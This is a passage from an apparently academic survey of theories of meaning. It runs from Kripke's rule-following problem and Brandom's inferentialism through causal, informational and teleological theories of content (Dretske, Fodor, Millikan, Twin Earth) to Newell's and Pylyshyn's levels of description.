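So far the rules have been written down. A speaker's rules are not, and Kripke argued in 1982, drawing on Wittgenstein, that nothing about a speaker settles which rule they follow. Suppose that you have never added a number as large as 57. Someone now asks you for 68 + 57 and you answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant *quus*:

*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if *x* and *y* are both less than 57,
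*x* quus *y* = 5 otherwise.

If so, you should have answered 5. Every sum you have done fits both readings, so your past answers don't refute the sceptic. It doesn't help to recall that you learned to count out two heaps and then count the combined heap, because the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way.

Kripke's main point is that meaning determines what someone should say, which can differ from what they are disposed to say. So even if you were disposed to answer 125 before anyone asked, that doesn't establish that you meant addition. Dispositions are finite, because some numbers are too long for anyone to take in, and they include dispositions to make mistakes. A child who regularly forgets to carry would answer 115, and we want to say that the child means addition and has got it wrong. If the child's dispositions fixed what "plus" meant, 115 would be the right answer to the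 child's question.

A defender of dispositions could count only the dispositions a speaker has in ideal conditions, with no tiredness, distraction or deceit. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such conditions probably can't be described without using the notion of meaning. For example, someone who understands "bachelor" may be unwilling to call an unmarried man a bachelor because they want to confuse the listener, or because they wrongly think he has married. To exclude all such cases, we would apparently have to specify that the speaker uses the word according to its meaning.

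Normativists describe use in terms of correctness from the start. But saying that you ought to answer 125 only states the fact that puzzled the sceptic, without explaining it. The American philosopher Robert Brandom holds that communities institute norms by treating some moves as correct and others as incorrect. But a community, like a person, has checked only a finite number of sums, so the sceptic can ask about everyone what Kripke asked about one person. Brandom can reply that he isn't trying to derive norms from behaviour described without them. This position is consistent, but it doesn't explain how meaning arises from things that have none.

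The need for norms also doesn't favour inference over reference. Fodor and Lepore, in *Brandom's Burdens*, point out that truth and representation are normative too, since we ought to believe truths and some representations are misrepresentations. If "plus" refers to addition, that is why 125 is the right answer. Explaining what makes it refer to addition rather than quaddition is as hard as explaining what makes one rule rather than another the norm.

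### Sellars and material inference

The rules for "and" apply whatever sentences it joins. Most words have no such rules. In 1953 the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars proposed that the meanings of these words depend on material inferences, which are good because of the non-logical words in them. In one of Brandom's examples, someone who knows that Pittsburgh lies west of Princeton infers that Princeton lies east of Pittsburgh. In another, someone who sees lightning infers that there will soon be thunder. Brandom holds that accepting such inferences is part of having the concepts of west, east, lightning and thunder.

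Many logicians would call these arguments incomplete. The argument about thunder becomes valid by its form alone if we add the premise "whenever there is lightning, thunder is heard soon afterwards", but that premise is false because some lightning is too far away to hear. The original inference can still be good, just as it can be reasonable to expect a heavy shower to wet the street although the street might have a roof. Sellars and Brandom conclude that people reason materially before they have any general principle to add. The word "if" then lets them turn an inference they previously only made into an explicit claim, "if there is lightning, there will be thunder", so that others can ask for reasons or object.

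Fodor and Lepore object to including thunder in the meaning of "lightning". Thunder follows lightning because of the laws of meteorology, regardless of what any society regards as appropriate. If grasping a concept required mastering all the good material inferences, they write, "only God has any concepts". Brandom had already answered that mastery comes in degrees. A metallurgist understands "tellurium" better than he does because she has been trained in more inferences. Fodor and Lepore think that she just knows more about tellurium, which seems the more natural description. We don't usually say that a chemist who discovers a new property of a metal has improved her grasp of a word. Brandom needs some inferences that the metallurgist and the beginner must share to disagree about the same metal.

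Sellars also recognised moves that begin or end outside language. Someone who sees a ripe tomato and says "this is red" makes a language-entry move. Someone who says "I shall open the window" and then opens it makes a language-departure move. Neither is an inference, since a tomato is not a premise and opening a window is not a conclusion, but both can be correct or incorrect. These moves connect the rules of language to perception and action. Brandom's theory includes correct circumstances of use for observation reports, so Fodor and Lepore are unfair when they complain that in it the application of words to things "more or less drops out". But Brandom does give inference the main role. He thinks that a response to red things becomes a claim about redness only if it can serve as a reason and can itself require reasons.

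### Keeping score in a conversation

Brandom pictures conversation as a game in which each person keeps score of what everyone has claimed and what everyone has a right to claim. A speaker who asserts something takes on a commitment to it and to its consequences. An entitlement is a right to a commitment, which the speaker may have to defend. Two claims are incompatible when commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other.

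Suppose that Maya and Ravi are in a station café. Maya looks at the clock, which shows 9.20, and remarks that the 9.15 to Leeds has left. Ravi looks out of the window and says that it is standing at platform 4. Maya takes back what she said and runs for the train. Ravi's score for Maya changes as follows:

| What happens | Maya's commitments | Her entitlement, in Ravi's view |
|---|---|---|
| Maya says that the train has left | The train has left; it is no longer in the station | Yes, because of the clock and the timetable |
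| Ravi reports that the train is at platform 4 | The same | None, because her claim is incompatible with what he sees |
| Maya withdraws and accepts Ravi's report | The train is at platform 4; they can still catch it | Yes, on Ravi's authority |

The clock and the timetable entitled Maya to say that the train had left, but they didn't commit her to saying so, since she might have suspected a delay. Once she claimed that it had left, she was also committed to the claim that it was no longer in the station. Ravi's report was a language-entry move, and Maya's run for the platform was a language-departure move. If she had doubted Ravi's eyesight, she could have kept her claim and denied that he was entitled to his. Each person keeps a separate score, and neither score is automatically right.

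Maya could not tell from the incompatibility alone which of the two claims to give up. Brandom (2025), in *Reasoning and Representing*, approves of Harman's remark that "There is no such thing as deductive inference." Harman meant that logic describes what follows from what, not what anyone should conclude. Someone who finds that their beliefs imply something absurd may do better to drop one of the beliefs. The rules of inference therefore limit which claims a person may accept and reject together, but the person chooses among the permitted combinations.

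Brandom also uses scorekeeping to explain how people report what others' claims are about. Before Maya changes her mind, Ravi could report that she believes that the 9.15 has left. He could also report that she believes *of the train at platform 4* that it has left, although Maya would reject the sentence "the train at platform 4 has left". In the second report, Ravi attributes to her the commitment that the train has left, but he takes responsibility himself for identifying it as the train at platform 4. He can therefore use "of" to say which train he takes her claim to be about, without implying that she would describe it that way.

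### The formal theory of Hlobil and Brandom

Ulf Hlobil and Brandom gave this picture a mathematical form in *Reasons for Logic, Logic for Reasons* (2024), and Hlobil (2026), in *First-Order Implication-Space Semantics*, extended it. The theory starts with pairs ⟨*G*, *D*⟩, where *G* is a set of premises and *D* is a set of conclusions, and with a set *I* that contains the good implications. On one reading, ⟨*G*, *D*⟩ is good if it is out of bounds to assert everything in *G* while denying everything in *D*. Medical and legal examples show what *I* has to allow:

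- A middle-aged man has chest pain spreading to his left arm. So he is probably having a heart attack.
- A signed contract requires a woman to pay $1,000. So she must pay $1,000.

Both inferences are good as they stand, but extra premises can make them bad. In classical logic, adding premises never makes a valid argument invalid. The first inference becomes bad if we add that the man's heart tracing and enzymes are normal and the pain gets worse when he breathes in, and the second if we add that she signed under duress.

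The theory identifies the role of an implication by the additions under which it is good. Hlobil and Brandom call the set of these additions its range of subjunctive robustness:

RSR⟨*G*, *D*⟩ = the set of all pairs ⟨*X*, *Y*⟩ for which ⟨*G* ∪ *X*, *D* ∪ *Y*⟩ is in *I*.

Here *G* ∪ *X* is the set of everything in *G* or *X*. For the inference about chest pain, the range would presumably include the extra premise that the man's shirt is blue, but not the one about his normal test results. Two implications have the same role if and only if they have the same range. A sentence *a* has one role as a premise, given by ⟨{*a*}, ∅⟩, and one as a conclusion, given by ⟨∅, {*a*}⟩, where ∅ is the empty set. Its content is the pair of these roles. This definition resembles Block's, which pairs the inferences leading to a sentence with those leading from it. But it uses good implications instead of the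 inferences people draw, and it includes what would spoil them.

Logical words then make features of *I* explicit. A set of premises implies "if *A* then *B*" exactly when those premises together with *A* imply *B*. This principle is attractive, but combining it with unrestricted chaining of implications causes a problem. Let *C* be the man's chest pain, *H* his probable heart attack and *N* the normal tests. *C* implies *H*, and in classical logic *H* implies "if *N* then *H*". If we could always chain implications together, *C* would imply "if *N* then *H*", and by the principle about "if", *C* and *N* together would imply *H*. But they don't. Hlobil and Brandom therefore give up unrestricted chaining, while other logicians who study such reasoning usually keep chaining and give up the principle about "if". Both choices have drawbacks, though everyday experience with long chains of "probably"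 makes chaining easier to give up.

The 2024 theory covered words such as "and" and "if", but not "every". Hlobil shows that the usual rules for "every" also need to change. In one example, there are two beer bottles in the fridge, and bottle 1, if it is in the fridge, is empty. It is reasonable to infer that there is still beer in the fridge, because people rarely keep empty bottles there. But the inference becomes absurd if we replace the premise about bottle 1 with the premise that every bottle in the fridge is empty. The usual rules allow us to replace a premise about one case with the corresponding premise about every case and keep the conclusion. Hlobil's system blocks this replacement but still endorses every argument valid in classical logic.

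Other recent work develops or applies the mathematics. *A Category-theoretic Reconstruction of Logical Expressivism* (2026) treats adding logical words as a mapping from one system of implications to a larger one. *Elenchus* (2026) applies inferentialism to databases of expert knowledge, which it treats as records of what the expert thinks follows from what.

The mathematics shows that one can define contents from a set of good implications, without starting from truth, and obtain classical logic as a special case. It doesn't show where the set comes from. Hlobil says that whether chest pain is a good reason to suspect a heart attack is a medical question, and that the formal theory includes such implications "by fiat".

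### Slurs

"Boche" is an old term of abuse for Germans. Dummett suggested that its meaning consists of two rules, which allow one to infer "*x* is Boche" from "*x* is German" and "*x* is cruel" from "*x* is Boche". This explains what is wrong with the word, since together the rules let its users conclude that someone is cruel just because they are German. But the philosopher Timothy Williamson pointed out that people who refuse to make these inferences still understand the word. We find such abuse offensive, he wrote, "because we understand it". Understanding a word therefore cannot require accepting its rules.

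Belnap's reply to "tonk" suggests that Dummett's rules give "Boche" no meaning. They let us infer "Merkel is cruel" from "Merkel is German", and neither sentence contains "Boche", so the rules are not conservative. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy instead proposes that "Boche" means the same as "German" and that its offensive associations are not part of its meaning. Williamson answers that most people refuse to use "Boche" according to the rules for "German" either. A normativist can reply that the inference from "German" to "Boche" is linguistically correct, but that people have moral reasons not to make it. Someone who identifies meaning with dispositions can't give this reply. The reply does require a way to separate linguistic norms from moral ones, and the obvious way, defining linguistic norms as those that come from meaning, is circular.

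Conservativeness is also too strict a test for ordinary words. Learning to use "temperature" let people infer from the height of a column of mercury that the ice on a pond would melt, which they might not have been able to infer before. Nobody thinks this made "temperature" meaningless. A word can therefore add new inferences without being faulty, and "Boche" is faulty because the inference it adds is bad.

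Brandom's distinction between commitment and entitlement offers a better answer. A person who calls someone "Boche" is committed to the claim that he is cruel, but is not entitled to it. Listeners can understand the word by keeping score on the people who use it, that is, by attributing this commitment to them without taking it on themselves. This answer requires changing the slogan that meaning lies in correct inference. The inference from "German" to "cruel" is not correct, so the meaning of a slur must depend on what its users commit themselves to, whether or not they should.

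### Whether judging comes before thinking of a thing

Brandom begins with whole judgements, such as "the train has left", rather than their parts, such as "the train", because only a whole judgement can be a reason for a conclusion. In a passage quoted in the lecture handout *Roles and Reasons*, Sellars held that judgements are essentially items that can occur in reasoning, and that concepts are such items indirectly, because they occur in judgements. In *Articulating Reasons*, Brandom therefore gives inference priority over reference when explaining meaning. He traces this order of explanation to Kant and the early work of Frege.

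Fodor and Lepore defend the opposite order, in which thinking *of* things comes before thinking *that* something is so. To think that the fire engine is red, one must be able to think of the fire engine and of being red. They accept that thoughts are the units of inference, but consider this compatible with thoughts being built from concepts. Similarly, a wall may be the smallest thing that can hold up a roof, but its bricks can still come first. They read Kant and Frege as criticising earlier philosophers for having a theory of reference but no theory of how we say something about what we refer to, which is a reason to add to the theory of reference rather than remove it.

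Brandom must then recover the parts of a judgement from inferences between whole judgements. He proposes to identify singular terms, expressions such as names that stand for particular things, by what happens when one replaces another. If "Samuel Clemens wrote *Tom Sawyer*" follows from "Mark Twain wrote *Tom Sawyer*", then the reverse inference is also good. Replacing one predicate with another can give an inference that is good in only one direction, since "this is coloured" follows from "this is red" but not the reverse.

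Fodor and Lepore reply with examples of one-way inferences between singular terms. Magdalen is a college of Oxford, so "Father was at Magdalen" implies "Father was at Oxford", but not the reverse. Similarly, if a big glass with a small glass inside it is full of water, the small glass is full too, but the small glass can be full when the big one is not.

These examples refute the proposal only if it concerns single sentences. Replacing "Magdalen" with "Oxford" is a good inference in "Father was at Magdalen" but a bad one in "Magdalen is a college". Brandom can require that the replacement be good in every simple sentence, and then no replacement of one name with another can be good in only one direction. If everything true of *a* is true of *b*, then "is the same thing as *a*", which is true of *a*, is also true of *b*, so *a* and *b* are the same thing. Replacing "red" with "coloured", by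 contrast, is good in simple sentences about any object, but the reverse is not. The repaired test, however, assumes that we can already divide a simple sentence into a subject and a predicate. Fodor and Lepore deny that substitution can supply this division. Grouping words that can replace one another while keeping a sentence grammatical produces classes of adverbs and prepositions as well as names, and the method gives no way to tell which class contains the names.

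Hlobil's formal system similarly assumes that sentences are already divided into words. To handle "every", he builds the items that stand in implications out of properties and objects, and he acknowledges that this may seem to conflict with inferentialism. He replies that the properties can be read as predicates and the objects as names, with the sentences they form getting their roles from social norms. This reading removes the reference to things but keeps the assumption about words. Brandom also faces a difficulty in explaining how the meanings of words combine into the meanings of sentences.

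Fodor and Lepore also attack Brandom's explanation of the word "of". Suppose the train at platform 4 has a driver from Hull, but Ravi wrongly thinks its driver is from York. It is still true that Maya believes of the train with the driver from Hull that it has left, though Ravi would not accept this description of the train. If Brandom says that Ravi *ought* to accept it, Fodor and Lepore reply that only God could obey such a norm, because only God knows every true description of a thing. This reply is weak, since they themselves say we ought to believe what is true, and nobody fully manages that either.

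Fodor and Lepore's more serious complaint is that Brandom relies on truth without admitting it. They argue that Ravi ought to accept the description because the driver is from Hull, regardless of anyone's score. For them, good inferences are those that preserve truth, and truth is a relation between symbols and the world. Brandom treats "true" and "refers" as words that help speakers endorse and connect claims, and denies that they name the relation from which meaning comes. On his view, the claim about the driver is correct or incorrect according to norms that nobody in the café may have fully grasped. Fodor and Lepore would ask what could make "Hull" correct and "York" incorrect under those norms, if not a connection between the word "Hull" and the city.

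## Meaning as a connection between symbols and the world

The simplest explanation of why "Hull" refers to Hull is that the word has the right connection with the city. Fodor and Lepore trace this approach to the British empiricists and jokingly call it the Old Testament of semantics, and inferential theories the New Testament. David Hume, one of these empiricists, thought the connection was resemblance. On his view, the word "dog" is associated with a mental image, which represents dogs because it looks like them.

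According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, the American philosopher Dennis Stampe argued in 1977 that representation depends on causes. A photograph is of Judy because she stood in front of the camera. Resemblance cannot be the right connection, because the photograph resembles Judy's identical twin Trudy just as closely. A dog also resembles its picture as much as the picture resembles the dog, but the dog does not represent the picture. Stampe's successors set out to describe the connection between symbols and things without mentioning meaning, intention or anything else that already involves content.

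### Information and the disjunction problem

Fred Dretske, who like Stampe worked at the University of Wisconsin, based a theory of content on information in 1981. By his definition, a signal *r* carries the information that *s* is *F* if and only if

P(*s* is *F* | *r* and *k*) = 1 and P(*s* is *F* | *k*) < 1,

where *k* is what the receiver already knows. For example, twelve rings in a stump carry the information that the tree lived for twelve years, provided that such trees always add one ring a year. The connection must hold by law and not by luck. The same rings also carry less specific information, such as that the tree lived for more than ten years. Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, explains that Dretske identified a symbol's content with the most specific information it carries about a thing.

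Unlike information, thoughts can be false. Suppose that a symbol, COW, occurs in Anna's brain when she sees a cow. One dark night, it also occurs when she sees a horse across a field. We want to say that she has mistaken the horse for a cow. But if horses on dark nights can cause COW, its occurrence guarantees only that there is a cow or a horse on a dark night. By Dretske's definition, that is the information COW carries, so Anna's thought is true. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because a disjunction is a statement with "or".

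Dretske answered that COW gets its content while Anna is learning. Her teacher makes sure she sees real cows clearly, and a horse that triggers COW after the lessons produces a false thought. Fodor objected that there is no definite moment when learning stops. More seriously, a horse on a dark night would also have triggered COW during the lessons if one had appeared. The information a symbol carries depends on what would cause it as well as on what does, so COW already carried the disjunctive information during the lessons. Dretske could add that the teacher would have corrected Anna. But then the content of COW would depend on what the teacher intended to teach, and intentions already have content.

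### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution, first published in 1987, starts from a difference between the two causes of COW. Horses trigger it only because cows do, but cows don't trigger it because horses do. Mariano, in *Double Disjunctivitis*, lists the conditions in Fodor's 1990 version. A symbol "X" means X if:

1. It is a law that Xs cause "X"s.
2. Xs actually cause some "X"s.
3. If anything else actually causes "X"s, its doing so depends on Xs' causing "X"s, and Xs' causing "X"s does not depend on it in return.
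4. Things other than Xs actually cause some "X"s.

Condition 3 is asymmetric dependence. Lancaster University's course notes *Fodor* compare it to the relation between paging people and naming them. You can't page someone who has no name, but people could have names even if nobody ever paged them.

We can apply the condition to Anna by supposing that each link is broken in turn. If horses no longer looked like cows in the dark, they would stop triggering COW, but cows would still trigger it. If cows stopped triggering COW, horses would stop too, since a horse triggers it only because it can be mistaken for a cow. So COW means cow, and Anna has made a mistake. The condition also rules out "cow or horse" as the meaning of COW, because the link between COW and that wider category depends on the link with cows, while cows could still trigger COW if horses did not.

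The dependence must hold at the time, regardless of history. A dog may salivate at a bell only because it used to salivate at food, but that past dependence does not make its salivating mean food.

Block objected that the sound "cow" might have meant tree, in which case trees would cause people to say it and cows would not. Fodor replied that this involves two changes, since cows lose their power to cause the word and trees gain it. Condition 3 concerns what would happen if cows lost their power and nothing else changed. Mariano answers that links between trees and the word can already exist independently of cows. Someone who once saw "cow" carved into a tree may think of the word on seeing trees, whether or not cows bring it to mind.

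A deeper difficulty is that cows trigger COW through their effects on the senses, such as a pattern of light on Anna's eye. If cows changed their appearance, they would stop triggering COW, but the old pattern would still trigger it. The link with cows therefore depends on the link with the pattern, so by this reasoning COW should mean the pattern. Many sights and sounds lead to COW, so no single pattern qualifies as its meaning. But cows don't qualify either, because the patterns would go on triggering COW without them. The distality problem is to explain why thoughts are about distant objects and not about their effects on the senses.

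Fodor also has to explain why the dependence holds without assuming that COW means cow, because the dependence is supposed to explain that meaning. This rules out the natural explanation, which is that COW means cow and Anna takes the horse for a cow. He could say instead that the horse triggers COW because it looks like a cow. This doesn't mention meaning, but it makes the appearance of cows the basic cause, which brings back the distality problem.

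Robert Rupert proposed in 1999 that a symbol for a natural kind, such as an animal species, refers to whichever kind triggers it most reliably in the thinker's actual life. Suppose Anna meets 10 cows, 9 of which trigger her symbol COW, and 200 horses, 20 of which do. Horses trigger COW more often, but their rate is only 20/200 = 0.1, while the rate for cows is 9/10 = 0.9, so COW refers to cows. The theory needs no judgements about what would happen if laws changed. But the question "What animal goes 'oink, oink'?" may trigger a small child's symbol for pigs more reliably than pigs do. Patterns on the eye also trigger a symbol at least as reliably as the animals that produce them, and Rupert can exclude these patterns only by denying that they are a natural kind. Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, examined 8 basic theories that rely only on probabilities, and 240 hybrids, and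 found none that solved both the disjunction and distality problems.

### Millikan and the frog

The height of a column of mercury can depend on air pressure as well as temperature. People who use the column as a thermometer treat the effect of pressure as a source of error, and the reverse is true if they use it as a pressure gauge. Nobody uses a brain as a measuring instrument, but natural selection can give its parts functions. According to the philosopher Ruth Millikan, a thing's function is roughly what earlier things of its kind did that explains why the kind survived. Hearts make a thumping noise as well as pumping blood, but their function is to pump, because pumping kept our ancestors alive.

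A frog snaps at small dark specks that move across its field of view. Most of them are flies, but the frog will also snap at a lead pellet. Any such speck triggers the same signal in the frog's brain, so an informational theory suggests that the signal means "small dark moving thing" and that the frog makes no mistake when it swallows a pellet.

Millikan looks instead at how the frog uses the signal. She distinguishes the system that produces a signal from the "consumer" that responds to it. *Teleosemantics* (2016) applies the distinction to monkeys' alarm calls, whose content depends on the circumstance in which the listeners' response would help them survive. In the frog, the consumer is the system that snaps and swallows. Snapping helped the frog's ancestors only when there was food in the right place, so the signal means something like "food there", and the frog is wrong about the pellet.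 The signal can have this meaning even if it is usually false, since frogs could survive while snapping mostly at drifting seeds if they also caught enough flies. Millikan also has an answer to the distality problem. The signal is about food rather than a pattern of light because the frog's ancestors were nourished by the food.

Fodor doubted that selection could distinguish such contents. If the specks in a frog's pond were nearly always flies, selection favoured snapping at specks as much as snapping at flies. Millikan can reply that food, not darkness or movement, explains why the snapping frogs survived. This is a good reply about specks, but it gives no reason to choose between "fly", "food" and "packet of protein", since flies were all of these. Egan, commenting on the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, extends the doubt to informational theories. She points out that whatever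 connects a mental state with cows also connects it with temporal stages of cows.

No one inherited a symbol for skyscrapers, so Millikan's theory must also explain learned concepts. She holds that natural selection acted on our ability to learn, and that what we learn gets its functions from that ability. Content still depends on history. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* discusses an imaginary man who comes into existence by chance as an exact physical copy of someone. Swampman would talk and act like the original, but on her theory he would have no thoughts about anything, because he has no ancestors and no past learning. Millikan accepts this consequence, which many people find incredible.

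### Twin Earth

In 1975 the philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet exactly like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers and taps has a complicated chemical formula, abbreviated XYZ, instead of H₂O. It looks and tastes like water, and people there call it "water". In his example it is 1750, and nobody on either planet knows modern chemistry. Oscar on Earth has a double on Twin Earth who matches him in every internal respect, but when Oscar says "water" he refers to H₂O, and his double refers to XYZ. Putnam concluded that meanings "ain't in the head". PhilPapers' *Externalism and Mental Causation* quotes these words for the general idea that mental content depends partly on the thinker's surroundings.

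Human bodies contain a lot of water, so Oscar's double can't really be an exact copy. Block's version of the thought experiment avoids this problem. A teenager and her double each think "Michael Jackson struts", but the double's hero can't strut and has a stuntman do it for him. The teenager's thought is true and her double's is false, although the two are internally identical.

The story refutes the view that short-armed role settles reference, because Oscar and his double make all the same inferences. It does not refute Harman or Block, who both let reference depend on things outside the thinker, nor does it establish any particular theory of how symbols connect to the world. Fodor's condition 3 has trouble with things that people can't tell apart. If H₂O stopped triggering Oscar's symbol, XYZ would stop being able to trigger it, and vice versa, so the dependence is symmetric. Condition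 2 prevents Oscar's symbol from meaning XYZ, which has never caused it. But it does not exclude the meaning "H₂O or XYZ", because H₂O belongs to that category and has caused the symbol many times.

### One concept at a time

On Fodor's theory, a vet, a butcher and a two-year-old can share a concept of cows despite having very different beliefs about them, because cows trigger the corresponding symbol in each of them. *Reference and Naturalism* (Bilgrami, 1998) calls this view atomism. In its pure form, it implies that someone could think about cows without being able to think about anything else. According to *Coping with informational atomism* (Jacob, 2020), Fodor rejected the alternative because he wanted psychology to have laws, which requires different people to have beliefs of the same kind, and because he detested relativism. Millikan's theory can also keep content separate from a thinker's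 other beliefs, since the frog's signal has its function whatever else the frog represents. Dretske's theory is less successful at this because his definition includes *k*, which stands for what the receiver already knows.

Robert Cummins objected in 1997 that people recognise animals by using what they know about them, such as that they have tails and four legs, so cows could not trigger COW in someone who had no other concepts. Fodor can agree that some beliefs must sustain the link between cows and COW, but insist that it does not matter which. The child may rely on mooing and the vet on anatomy, and COW has the same content in both. This reply protects the claim that the vet and the child share a concept, but does not make it any more plausible that a person could have only one concept.

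Atomism also makes Frege's puzzle harder. If "London" and "Londres" mean only the city, Kripke's Pierre seems to contradict himself. Fodor answers that Pierre's mental symbols for London differ in form but not in content. Bilgrami objects with another of Kripke's cases, in which a man hears of Paderewski the pianist and Paderewski the politician without realising that they are the same person. There is only one name, so Fodor has to suppose that the man has two mental symbols. Bilgrami points out that we suppose this because the man fails to make certain inferences, so inferential role is what distinguishes the symbols. Fodor could reply that the inferences are only evidence for two symbols, which would exist in the man's brain anyway. He would then need a way to count symbols that does not rely on inference.

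### Thermostats and parrots

Inferential theorists think that reliable connections to the world are too common to explain meaning. Thermostats respond reliably to temperature, and iron reliably rusts in the damp. Brandom's example is a parrot that has learned to squawk "that's red" at red things. It may sort colours as well as a person does, but it doesn't infer that the thing is coloured, and it won't take the remark back on learning that the light is red. Brandom concludes that the parrot hasn't made a claim.

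Fodor also wanted to avoid what he called pansemanticism, the doctrine that everything means something, and his conditions exclude the thermostat. If only temperature operates its switch, the thermostat fails condition 4. If a magnet sometimes does so, it fails condition 3, because the magnet would work even if temperature had no effect. But the same reasoning might also exclude the brain, because an electrode could trigger COW whether or not cows could. In people without electrodes, random activity in nerve cells might do the same.

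The parrot is harder to exclude. An orange ball in poor light may make it squawk "that's red" only because red things make it squawk that, which satisfies condition 3. Fodor could accept that some state of the parrot's brain represents red but deny that the parrot understands the English sentence. Millikan can reply instead that if the parrot squawks because squawking has brought it nuts, the function of the noise is to get nuts, not to inform anyone about colours.

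But Millikan holds that the frog's signal can be true or false, even though the frog is no better than the parrot at giving reasons. Her theory explains how an animal can be wrong about its surroundings, which Brandom's is not meant to do. Millikan's theory does not explain what more a person understands by knowing that red things are coloured.

### Logical words and things that do not exist

Causal theories have trouble with symbols such as "not" and the plus sign, which do not refer to anything that could cause a thought. Causal theorists usually reply that their conditions are sufficient for meaning but not necessary, so some symbols may get their meanings in another way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that conceptual role semantics might account for these symbols. This is reasonable, given how well Gentzen's rules work for "and", but it means giving up on explaining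 all content by a single kind of connection. Theories based on function can accommodate these symbols a little more easily, since a symbol can have a function without responding to anything. However, the obvious function of "not" is its role in reasoning, which is what conceptual role semantics already uses to explain meaning.

Unicorns have never caused anyone to think of them either. Fodor could say that a law still connects unicorns with the symbol UNICORN, because a law can hold even if nothing satisfies it. But he would have to drop condition 2, which requires real unicorns to have caused some occurrences of the symbol, and he could then no longer use that condition to deal with Twin Earth. He could instead treat UNICORN as a combination of symbols for horses and horns, each with its own causes.

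Names of particular things that do not exist are harder to explain. In the nineteenth century, some astronomers believed in a planet called Vulcan that orbited closer to the sun than Mercury does. Laws relate properties, not individuals, so there can be no law about Vulcan itself. Causal theorists could treat the name as short for "the planet inside Mercury's orbit", but Kripke's example of Moses suggests that names don't work like that, since we can refer to people even if our descriptions of them are wrong.

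## Whether only some levels of description may mention meaning

Millikan holds that a signal in a frog's brain means "food there", although only a few cells may carry it. Hofstadter gave no meaning to the signals in his ant colony and reserved meaning for the far larger teams he called symbols. He and Millikan disagree about whether small parts can have meaning, but the slogan that meaning exists only at a high level can also be read as either of two weaker claims.

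One weaker claim, about vocabulary, is that low-level descriptions have no words for meaning. A textbook on cell membranes, for example, never states what an ion is about. This is true but proves little. A chemist can describe every fibre and pigment in a ten-pound note without using the word "pound", and the note is still worth ten pounds. The other weaker claim, about explanation, is that people who use only low-level descriptions miss patterns that talk of beliefs and meanings captures. Someone could accept this and still think that small parts have meaning. A historian might need to mention a general's beliefs to explain a battle even if single cells in the general's brain had contents of their own.

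### Newell's knowledge level

Newell (1980), in *The Knowledge Level*, added a new level to those that computer engineers already used. His levels run from electronic devices up to knowledge, and a chess computer has a description at each:

| Level | What the system processes | The chess computer at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Device | electrons and magnetic domains | electrons cross a transistor |
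| Circuit | currents and voltages | the voltage on a wire rises |
| Logic | bits | a 0 in a register changes to a 1 |
| Symbol, or program | symbolic expressions | the program changes the queen's listed square from d1 to d5 |
| Knowledge | knowledge | the computer knows that its queen can take the pawn |

Engineers can build each level out of the one below and describe it in its own terms, so a programmer need not know any electronics. At the knowledge level, the system is an agent with goals, possible actions and a body of knowledge. A single law, the principle of rationality, governs its behaviour: if an agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it will select that action. When a friend wants to eat with us and knows where the restaurant is, we rely on this law to expect her there, without needing a theory of how her brain stores the address.

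Newell defined knowledge as whatever an observer can ascribe to an agent so that its behaviour follows from the principle of rationality. This knowledge cannot be a list stored inside the agent, because the list would be endless. A good chess player knows whether the queen can take the pawn, whether it could do so if the bishop moved, and so on without limit. The player's brain holds symbols and processes that can produce such answers when the player needs them to pursue a goal.

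Newell held that levels "really exist, as much as anything exists". He argued that anyone can ignore an object's colour and consider only its mass, but only circuits with a special organisation have a logic-level description. This is a good argument about logic circuits, which engineers can build to order. It is weaker for the knowledge level, because the definition of that level mentions an observer and no physical structure corresponds to what the observer ascribes. Newell treated the existence of the knowledge level as a scientific hypothesis that could turn out to be wrong.

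He also admitted that the knowledge level is radically incomplete. In a story by Frank Stockton, a princess must signal to her lover which of two doors to open, knowing that a tiger waits behind one and a beautiful rival behind the other. A full account of what she knows and wants does not predict her choice. Explaining other facts about behaviour also requires a lower level of description. Young and West (2018), in *Exploring the Reality of the Knowledge Level*, point out that we can predict that someone who knows the answer to a question will give it, but how long they take depends on how their memory represents the answer.

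Newell therefore accepted that explanations are lost without the knowledge level, but he did not confine meaning to it. He wrote that the knowledge level assumes that knowledge is about things but does not explain how. Part of the explanation belongs to the symbol level, where a data structure represents something because procedures transform it in ways that fit an interpretation. This account resembles an inferential theory of meaning, and it gives meaning to items that Hofstadter would place well below thought.

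### Patterns that lower levels miss

Pylyshyn argued for the claim about explanation with an example in his 1984 book *Computation and Cognition*. A pedestrian sees a car skid into a pole, runs to a telephone and dials 9 and then 1. Most people in North America can predict that the next digit will be 1, because the pedestrian has recognised an emergency and knows the number for help. The pedestrian could have heard the crash instead of seeing it, or learned of it from a shouting child, and could have dialled with either hand. These cases have little in common as patterns of light, sound and muscle movement. They belong together because in each case someone believes there has been an accident and wants help.

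His symbolic and physical levels capture other patterns. Most people take longer to multiply XXIV by XVII than 24 by 17, although the numbers are the same, so the difference must come from the code. Alcohol slows both calculations for chemical reasons. LibreTexts' *The Cognitive Vocabulary* describes this as a difficulty for early cognitive science, since the level researchers chose determined which systems they grouped together and which laws they found.

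Pylyshyn thought that only some processes in the brain need a description in terms of content. He proposed a test for these, called cognitive penetrability. If a person's beliefs and goals can change what a process does in a way that makes sense given those beliefs, the theorist must mention what the beliefs are about. If they cannot, biological laws may be enough. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even after the viewer has measured them. The process that produces the illusion therefore fails the test, while the decision to phone for help passes it. The test seems a sensible way to find out where explanations need content, but Marr's followers would point out that it does not establish that the process behind the illusion has none.

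The philosopher Daniel Dennett approached the same patterns through what he called the intentional stance. In the method Young and West quote from him, one treats a system as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act to satisfy those desires. Newell thought that he and Dennett were describing the same class of systems, except that Dennett made the levels depend on the observer.

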